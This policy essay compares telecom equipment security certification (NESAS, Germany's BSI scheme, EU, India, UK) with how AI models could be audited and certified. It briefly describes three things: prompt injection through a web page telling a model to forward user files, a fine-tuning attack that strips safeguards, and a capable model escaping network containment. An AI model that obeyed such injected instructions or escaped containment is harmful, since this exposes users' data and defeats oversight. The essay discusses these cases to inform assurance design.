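Added tools can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful action. If a hospital's model can only write summaries and it describes the wrong patient, a doctor might notice. If the model can also send email, it could send the summary to a stranger before anyone reads it. Tools also expose a model to new inputs. With a web browser, for example, it could read a page where someone has hidden an instruction to forward the user's files. A laboratory that tested the model without a browser would have had no reason to try this attack.

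Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The nearest telecom equivalent is an operator changing a base station's settings, but the effects of fine-tuning are much harder to predict. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed many of its safeguards. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. A hospital that fine-tuned a model to follow its preferred format for summaries would therefore have to test the model's safeguards as well as the format.

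### One model with two scores

Results can also depend heavily on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that places models in unfamiliar interactive environments and leaves them to work out what to do. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

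The standard setup makes it easier to compare developers' models, while the adapted one may be closer to what a skilled customer could achieve. But if the scores measured a dangerous ability instead of general reasoning, and a regulator had set a limit of 80%, the choice of setup would determine whether the model exceeded it.

The right test setup therefore depends on the question. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, evaluators should use the setup that brings out its best performance, because attackers will look for that setup too. To find out how often a model leaves allergies out of a hospital's summaries, they should use that hospital's own instructions, tools and settings. NESAS already requires laboratories to describe the testing environment, and a report on an AI model needs at least as much detail.

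### When the next model arrives before the report

Even when everyone agrees on what a release is, a developer can release new models before an audit of the last one is finished. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). An audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels takes a few weeks to a few months. At that pace, Google would release about three more models during a six-week audit.

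Google would also release about 30 models a year. Auditing each one separately, at $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. Google could afford this, but it would have more trouble finding enough qualified evaluators. New models do not always replace old ones, so a report on an earlier model may still be useful to customers who keep using it.

Evaluators could save work by reusing results for closely related models, but they would need evidence that the models behave alike in the respects tested. A smaller version of a model might write summaries as good as the original's but be easier to trick into revealing them.

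### Models that never go on sale

NESAS evaluates only releases offered to operators. This is sensible for base stations, because an unfinished one in a vendor's laboratory is unlikely to harm anyone outside. But AI developers may let a new model write software, run experiments or use the company's computers before its release. The OpenAI research model that gained limited internet access in 2026 was not on sale, so a scheme that began when customers could buy a model would have started too late to cover it.

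Outsiders are also less likely to notice problems with an internal model. Users complained about GPT-4o within days, but a model used only by staff has no outside users to complain. Its mistakes may still reach the company's customers indirectly, for instance if it writes flawed code for a product they use.

California has addressed part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. This gives the state some information about unreleased models, but it comes from the developers rather than from outside evaluators.

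An assurance scheme could use other events as triggers, requiring an evaluation before staff outside the research team can use a model, before the model gets internet access, or before it can change important software without a person's approval. These events are easier to identify than the moment when a model becomes dangerous, and the evaluation would take place before the model gains new opportunities to do harm.

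Evaluating every internal version of a model would be impractical, since a developer may save many versions during one training run. Evaluators could instead examine the computers and access controls that contain those versions. If an outside laboratory confirms that no program on a group of computers can reach the internet, the result can apply to many successive models, as long as nobody changes the network. But a more capable model might find a way out that earlier ones missed, so the result should also state how capable a model the laboratory assumed.

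### Deciding when to test again

The simplest remedy for outdated results is to set a threshold for changes that require new tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, for example, required a new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The time limit was useful because small changes can together matter as much as one large one.

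The amount of computation a customer uses for fine-tuning is a poor basis for deciding when to repeat safety tests. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. That threshold may work well for assigning legal duties, but as a trigger for safety tests it would miss the fine-tuning on ten examples that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

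A threshold based on behaviour would be better, but evaluators should compare each new version with the last one they fully tested, not just with its predecessor. Suppose a hospital requires a full evaluation whenever an update raises the rate of missed allergies by more than 0.1 percentage points. Ten updates that each add 0.05 points would raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.6% without triggering an evaluation.

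Continuous monitoring can find unannounced changes. A laboratory could send a service the same 200 confidential test questions every day and investigate when the answers changed noticeably. This costs little, but it only covers the questions in the set, and some variation in the answers is normal. The laboratory would also have to judge whether a change was for the worse.

Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose choosing audit methods according to how quickly the thing being audited changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, review major changes such as new models when they occur, and use automated monitoring for the behaviour and settings of live services. This suits AI better than a single two-year validity period, but evaluators need access to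 the developer's systems between audits, which developers have so far rarely offered.

Incident reports can reveal failures that tests and monitoring were not designed to detect. California's law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to inform an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But developers can only report incidents they know about, and a hospital may not realise that a patient received the wrong drug because a model left out an allergy. A scheme should therefore accept reports from customers too, and pass them to the laboratory that tested the model.

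Someone must also be able to withdraw a result. Under the GSMA's 2023 rules, a committee of three uninvolved people could revoke a product evaluation, but it acted only when parties disagreed about how to interpret or apply the scheme's rules. Finding a serious flaw would not by itself have led to a withdrawal.

Brundage and colleagues instead propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. For the hospital's record-summarising model, the conditions might include unchanged weights, system prompt and tools, only typed letters as input, and no unresolved reports of serious errors. If the hospital started giving the model scanned letters, the finding about missing allergies would lapse, but the laboratory's finding that only named administrators can change the instructions would remain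 valid.

Automatic withdrawal needs an exception for urgent repairs, because it would otherwise discourage them, just as a strict rule on patches would. A scheme could let a result remain provisionally valid for 30 days after a security fix, while the laboratory repeats the tests that the fix might affect. The public register would mark the result as provisional. For other changes, the developer should keep the tested version available until the new one has passed, so the hospital does not have to choose between an untested model and none at all.

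## Who requires assurance and who accepts the results

An up-to-date test report is of little use to a vendor if its customers ignore it or another country insists on its own tests. A vendor may volunteer for assessment because a good report helps it sell. A buyer may require the report in a contract. A regulator may accept the report as evidence that a company has met its obligations, but allow other evidence too. Or the law may ban the use of uncertified products.

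Who requires the assurance matters most when a product fails its evaluation. A vendor that volunteered can keep the failure private. If a customer required the report, the vendor may lose a contract, and if a country's law requires a certificate, the vendor may be unable to sell the product there. NESAS began as a voluntary scheme, but Germany has since based a legal requirement on it.

### Who has taken part in NESAS

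NESAS appealed to vendors mainly because it offered one audit in place of many. If 40 operators each audited a vendor on site for four days every two years, the vendor would host auditors for 160 days in that period, compared with about four under NESAS. The vendor saves that time only if the operators cancel their own visits, and GSMA makes clear that NESAS does not replace the requirements of operators or states. Individual governments added to the pressure by starting to regulate the security of mobile equipment (GSMA, 2023).

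GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme Conformance Results* lists 58 product evaluations that five laboratories carried out for five vendors between January 2020 and May 2024. GSMA's *NESAS Results* lists nine process audits that were current in mid-2024.

| Vendor | Product evaluations, January 2020 to May 2024 | Current process audits, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 27 | 3 |
| ZTE | 16 | 0 |
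| Ericsson | 8 | 3 |
| Nokia | 6 | 1 |
| Samsung | 1 | 1 |
| Mavenir | 0 | 1 |

Huawei and ZTE account for 43 of the 58 evaluations, or about three-quarters. Both had much to gain if governments judged equipment by tests rather than by country of origin. The gap between them and other vendors is somewhat smaller than these figures imply, because network functions often have separate entries in the list. For example, three of Huawei's entries from December 2020 are for the same version of one software product.

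The list also includes products that were evaluated twice, which suggests that one evaluation was not always enough. A laboratory at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state research institute, evaluated seven of ZTE's 5G core functions between January and March 2021. Palindrome Technologies, an American company, evaluated the same seven functions in the same software version in May 2021. The GSMA doesn't give ZTE's reasons for the second evaluation, but customers outside China may have had more confidence in an American laboratory.

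One company, atsec, carried out all nine audits. It also audited ZTE in May 2024, according to GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Summary Audit Report* (2024), and Ericsson in May 2025, according to GSMA's 2025 summary report. Vendors could have chosen NCC Group instead, but these results depend heavily on one firm's judgement.

Vendors have continued to use the scheme. atsec lists GSMA evaluations of Huawei and Ericsson products in December 2024 and of Nokia and Ericsson products in July 2025, and its telecom page also lists one of a Huawei product in May 2026. Participation is therefore concentrated among a few large vendors, the ones that can best afford it.

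### How Germany added a certification body

Under the GSMA's own scheme, an operator receives a laboratory's report and decides how much to rely on it. Germany gave part of that decision to its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). A laboratory still tests the product and checks the vendor's evidence, but the BSI's certification body then decides whether to certify that release. Operators there no longer have to interpret the report alone, and they cannot accept a component that the BSI has not certified.

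BSI opened this scheme in July 2022, when certification was still voluntary. In mid-2024, BSI's *Certified products according to NESAS CCS-GI* listed one valid certificate, issued in January 2023 for a ZTE base station. In July 2024, the German government and operators agreed that the operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026, so certification did not settle whether Germany trusted ZTE as a supplier.

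A 2021 security law created the legal duty. The BSI's *Public 5G Networks* explains that critical components have needed a certificate before their first use in public 5G networks since 1 January 2026, though equipment already in use can stay. The BSI accepts three schemes, including Common Criteria, but for functions in the 5G core it accepts only its own version of NESAS.

In principle, a country that adopts NESAS needs to add little besides the certification body, but the BSI added more. Version 2.0 of its scheme, published in July 2025, introduced a systematic vulnerability assessment, which partly provides the attack analysis that 3GPP had postponed. It also lets laboratories take existing test environments into account and adapt the tests to a product's security features. These changes may be improvements, but they also make it harder to use a GSMA report in Germany without further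 work.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, represents both vendors and operators. In a position paper, Bitkom (2025) supported certification in principle but warned against a German scheme separate from the rest of Europe. The English version, in Euro Security's *Bitkom* (2025), describes several practical problems:

- Vendors usually update their 5G core software every three months, and it was unclear how certification could keep up.
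- The BSI listed only three test centres and did not plan to let vendors use their own laboratories.
- A certificate from one approved scheme did not count for a product that the BSI had assigned to another.
- Vendors might have to certify the same software separately for each operator's computing platform.

The last problem could multiply the work. Germany has four mobile network operators. If each ran a vendor's software on a different platform and installed every quarterly release, the vendor would need up to 16 certificates a year for one product, instead of four. Bitkom proposed certifying the software separately from the platforms. That would save work, but a laboratory might then miss flaws that arise only when the two run together.

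Bitkom also feared that a shortage of certified components could freeze German 5G networks as they stood on 31 December 2025. Mavenir, a network software company, announced the first certificate for a critical 5G core component on 15 June 2026, five and a half months after the duty began. It covers Mavenir's Network Repository Function, a directory that other core functions use to find one another. Mavenir (2026) said it hoped to have the rest of its core products certified by the third quarter. The certificate is for version 24.4.2, patch 4. The version number appears to refer to the fourth quarter of 2024, which would make the software well over a year old when the certificate was announced.

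Operators could keep using installed equipment, and some products had longer transition periods, so the delay doesn't prove that German networks stopped improving. atsec has since described several completed certifications as a sign that the scheme works. But Bitkom (2026) complained in July that the BSI had given some vendors and operators no information about their applications for more than 12 months.

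The German government now wants to narrow the certification duty. Its bill to amend the telecommunications law, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Telekommunikationsgesetzes* (2026), went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, on 14 August 2026. According to Bitkom, the bill would require certification only for critical components in the core network, though regulators could extend the duty to other components. Bitkom welcomed the change because it sees much less risk outside the core.

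Bitkom also wants first certifications to take no more than a month, and a certificate to count as granted if the BSI has not decided by then. A deadline would help operators plan, but automatic approval is a worse idea, because an operator could not tell whether the BSI had found the product acceptable or had run out of time. Refunding the fee after a missed deadline, or letting another certification body take over, would put pressure on the BSI without certifying untested products.

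### Why Europe has no common 5G certificate

Germany went ahead alone partly because the European Union was slow. In February 2021 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to prepare a certification scheme for 5G. To keep the work manageable, ENISA planned to cover only the parts of 5G that member states had selected. Five years later there was still no 5G scheme. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reported in January 2026 that the EU had adopted only one certification scheme since 2019, based on Common Criteria, and that complicated procedures had delayed the others.

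A planned scheme for cloud services met a different obstacle, as member states disagreed over whether it should cover more than technical security, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* of 20 January 2026, for a new Cybersecurity Act, would limit certification to technical risks and deal with supply chain risks separately in the same law. This should make technical schemes easier to agree on, because governments would not have to settle their views on foreign suppliers first.

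Certification under a European 5G scheme would remain voluntary unless EU or national law made it compulsory, so member states could differ on whether operators had to use it. But a vendor could still offer the same certificate in every member state.

### What India and the United Kingdom require

India set up its own testing regime. Rules from 2017 forbid companies to sell, import or use telecom equipment in India without prior testing and certification. For security, the National Centre for Communication Security writes the requirements, designates the laboratories and issues the certificates. By August 2025 mandatory security certification applied to internet routers, Wi-Fi equipment for customers' premises, and the Session Management Function, which manages a phone's data connections in a 5G core. India had postponed some of the starting dates. That month its Department of Telecommunications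 cut evaluation fees per product from 200,000–350,000 rupees to 10,000–50,000 rupees.

India's requirements for 5G functions draw heavily on 3GPP's specifications. A vendor of a Session Management Function may therefore face many of the same tests in India and Germany, but need a separate certificate for each country. The GSMA created NESAS to prevent this duplication.

The UK does not require telecom equipment to be certified. Its Telecommunications (Security) Act of November 2021 makes operators responsible for the security of their networks, including risks from their suppliers. Regulations took effect in October 2022, and a code of practice gives the largest operators deadlines between March 2024 and March 2028. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover. Operators therefore have a strong reason to question their vendors, even though the law does not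 oblige vendors to join any scheme.

The British rules treat outside schemes as evidence for the operator to examine. Under the National Cyber Security Centre's Vendor Security Assessment, third-party evidence is one source among several, so a NESAS report cannot replace the operator's own assessment. The code of practice says that if a vendor claims to have passed a scheme such as NESAS or Common Criteria, the operator's contract should require it to share the full findings. An operator that sees only a summary might not learn which functions the vendor left out of the evaluation.

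| Place | Main dates | Who has the duty | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Scheme since July 2022, compulsory since January 2026 | Operators, before first use of a critical component | A certificate from an approved scheme |
| EU | 5G scheme requested in February 2021, still not adopted in January 2026 | Nobody, unless EU or national law says so | A European certificate, once the scheme exists |
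| India | General rules since 2017, applied to one type of equipment after another | Anyone who sells, imports or uses the equipment | An Indian certificate |
| UK | Act of 2021, deadlines until March 2028 | Operators | The operator's own assessment, which can include outside reports |

The British approach avoids the wait for certification and lets operators take into account how they will use the equipment. However, each operator may ask the same vendor different questions, and a small operator may lack the experts to judge the answers. A certificate spares the small operator that work but makes everyone depend on how quickly the certifier works. Governments also have a reason to want their own checks, because voters will blame them rather than a foreign laboratory if an attack cuts off the country's phones.

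### No evidence yet of fewer flaws or attacks

There is no public evidence that NESAS or any of these national regimes has reduced flaws in equipment or attacks on networks. The GSMA publishes who passed, but not how evaluated products performed afterwards. atsec's *The Journey Begins* says certification provides "meaningful assurance", but atsec sells evaluations and gives no figures on flaws or attacks. Bitkom calls the effectiveness of German certification highly questionable, but it also gives no figures, and its members have to pay for certification.

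The schemes may still work. British inspections of Huawei's equipment found many problems that operators could then fix, though the inspectors had far deeper access than a NESAS laboratory has.

A useful study would not have to be very large. Suppose researchers followed 20 evaluated releases and 20 similar unevaluated ones for a year, and people found 40 serious flaws in the first group and 60 in the second. If the discoveries were independent, the difference of 20 would have a standard error of about

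√(40 + 60) = 10

The difference would be twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Other explanations would be harder to rule out. Vendors that volunteer may already write better software, and researchers may find more flaws in some products only because they examine those products more closely. Germany's new requirement could help, because the law, not the vendor, determines which products need a certificate. Researchers could compare the same vendors' core software before and after January 2026, if somebody collects the data.

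AI schemes can avoid this gap by planning the study before assessments begin. For example, hospitals could record allergies missed by certified and uncertified models in the same way. After a few years, a government would then know whether certification had protected patients.

### What AI developers must do now

Most current rules for AI developers require them to assess their own models and disclose information. Few require an outside assessor.

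The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

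The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before there are common standards to audit against, whereas the GSMA approved the NESAS requirements before auditors applied them. Starting early lets auditors get to know the companies, but a company could also negotiate a narrow contract before anyone has defined what the audit should cover. Standards for internal controls would be more like the requirements for a NESAS process audit than like tests of a model's behaviour.

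The US government also wants to examine models itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but after these interventions developers may not feel free to refuse access.

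Vendors assessed under NESAS can read the requirements in advance. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Even if some tests must stay secret, the government could publish its procedure, the kinds of risk it tests for, and who can order a delay.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is an example of regulatory recognition because it gives providers one way to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign it must show compliance by other means.

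Signatories also agree to have independent external evaluators assess these models, with two main exceptions. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are few, but it gives developers little reason to help train more. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

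California and New York rely on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but does not require them to hire an auditor.

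The UK has concentrated on the supply of assessors and has not required any developer to use them. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the government promised £11 million for new assurance methods and said it would convene a group to prepare for professional certification of assessors. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks. According to Business Quarter (December 2026), Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill.

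| Source of the duty | Outside assessment | Main date | If a company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty, because the commitments are voluntary |
| US access framework | Government may examine a model before release | June 2026 | No formal penalty, but the government has used export controls |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories use external evaluators, with exceptions | Enforcement since August 2026 | Fines or restrictions on sale |
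| California | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part | January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | None required | January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| UK | None required | Roadmap of September 2025 | Nothing |

### Who could fill the empty roles

AI has no settled counterparts yet to the bodies that write tests and run schemes in telecoms. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association like the GSMA, but it represents companies that develop models, whereas the GSMA represents operators, which buy equipment and suffer if it fails. The Forum could contribute technical knowledge, but buyers would have good reason to object if it also set the pass mark.

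The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are better placed to write tests for dangerous capabilities, because they have tested unreleased models and can handle secret information. Doctors' associations and health regulators know more than either body about what a good patient summary contains. AI may therefore need tests from several organizations, just as the GSMA now accepts specifications from standards bodies other than 3GPP.

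The European Commission's AI Office already supervises general-purpose models in the EU and could be the scheme owner there. National accreditation bodies could assess whether laboratories are competent to run documented tests. Certification could come last, and only for requirements that can be tested with a clear result. Germany had several years of 3GPP specifications to work from before it made certificates compulsory, and its first certificate for a core network product still came late.

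Governments also need their own experts. BSI takes part in GSMA and 3GPP committees, so it helps develop some of the rules on which it later bases certificates. An AI regulator that only received finished reports would find it harder to notice what the tests left out.

### Whether buyers can enforce assurance

Telecom operators can push vendors to get outside assurance by refusing to buy without it, because each country has few operators and each places large orders. If one of Germany's four operators rejects a vendor's base stations, the vendor may lose a substantial part of its German business for years. Some people may hope that AI customers will have enough of this power to make AI laws unnecessary.

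A hospital has much less influence. If it spends $500,000 a year with a developer whose revenue is $20 billion, the developer would lose only 0.0025% of its revenue if the hospital left. Hospitals could gain influence by buying together, and a national health service or a defence ministry already buys on a large scale. Cloud companies that sell other developers' models could also set conditions, though some of them develop models themselves or own shares in developers.

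Large buyers could do a lot about the problems they care about. A group of 200 hospitals could refuse to buy any record-summarising model without a report on whether its summaries omit allergies. The hospitals would know what they wanted measured, and their patients would benefit. They could also copy the UK's code of practice by demanding the full findings, not just a certificate.

But the hospitals would have little reason to pay for tests of whether the same model can help someone build a biological weapon. The victims would mostly be other people, and buying a different model would not make this one any safer. A telecom operator's interests are closer to the public's, because an attack on its network harms both its customers and its own business. Even so, the UK and Germany did not rely on those interests alone and imposed legal duties on operators.

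Buyers have no influence over a model that a developer uses only internally. For such models, and for risks that fall mostly on outsiders, assurance depends on governments or on the developers' own commitments. Governments could still work through buyers where buyers are effective, as the UK does in its telecom rules. For example, a government could make hospitals responsible for checking the models they use, provided it also gave small hospitals a shared assessment to rely on.

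### When competitors agree on safety standards

If governments are slow, developers might want to agree on standards among themselves. Under competition law, companies may generally develop common technical standards if the process is open and the benefits outweigh any harm to competition. They may not use a standard as cover for fixing prices, limiting output or shutting out a rival.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited about 230 people to join a standards association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability just because many governments routinely adopted the association's code. Large AI developers could create the same problem if they filled a standards committee with their supporters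 and chose tests that only they could afford.

The GSMA states that its NESAS documents comply with its antitrust policy, and it leaves each operator free to decide what to buy. Operators would take a greater antitrust risk by agreeing to boycott every vendor without a NESAS report than by agreeing on how to run a port scan. The 200 hospitals would likewise take a greater risk by agreeing on a boycott than by agreeing on a test method.

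On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders took part in an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

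Public statements that development should slow down do not by themselves prove an agreement, but the suit shows why developers should keep discussions of testing separate from discussions of release dates. Discussing how to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks probably carries fairly low legal risk, especially if outsiders take part and the results are public. A promise that none of them will release a model before a certain date is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

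Some safety measures require joint restraint, since a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law that applies to every developer is the safest way to achieve this. Encouragement from officials protects developers less, because American courts have long held that informal government approval does not make an illegal agreement legal. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could describe which meetings and exchanges of test results are acceptable without giving companies general permission to coordinate.

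### Accepting another country's results

Developers sell the same model in many countries, so separate national tests could soon recreate the problem that led to NESAS. If ten countries each required a six-week evaluation from the same team of specialists, the team would need more than a year to test one model, and the developer would probably have replaced it by then.

Common Criteria has the most developed system for recognising certificates across borders. ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) describes its recognition arrangement as an international agreement to harmonise evaluations and recognise certificates. But since 2014 members have generally had to recognise only evaluations up to the second of the seven assurance levels, or those based on jointly developed protection profiles. Governments will accept a foreign certificate more readily for a fairly basic check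 than for one that depends on deep access and expert judgement.

The GSMA similarly encourages scheme owners to accept auditors and laboratories that others have authorised, so that a vendor can run each evaluation only once. Germany and India show that a government can adopt much of the industry's method and still require its own certificate.

For AI, governments have begun with joint testing. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a trial in which several countries tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Such exercises let institutes learn why their results differ before any legal requirement depends on those results. They are easier with a model whose weights are public, because no institute has to ask the developer for access.

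Countries could start by sharing evidence while reaching their own verdicts. A British laboratory might test a model for cyberattack abilities and give a German regulator the logs, the test setup and an identifier for the weights. The regulator could repeat 1% of the tests, add some in German, and apply its own limit. It would save most of the cost of testing and still decide for itself how much risk Germans should bear. This would work less well between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side might suspect the other of hiding its best results or using the tests to learn about its rival's models.
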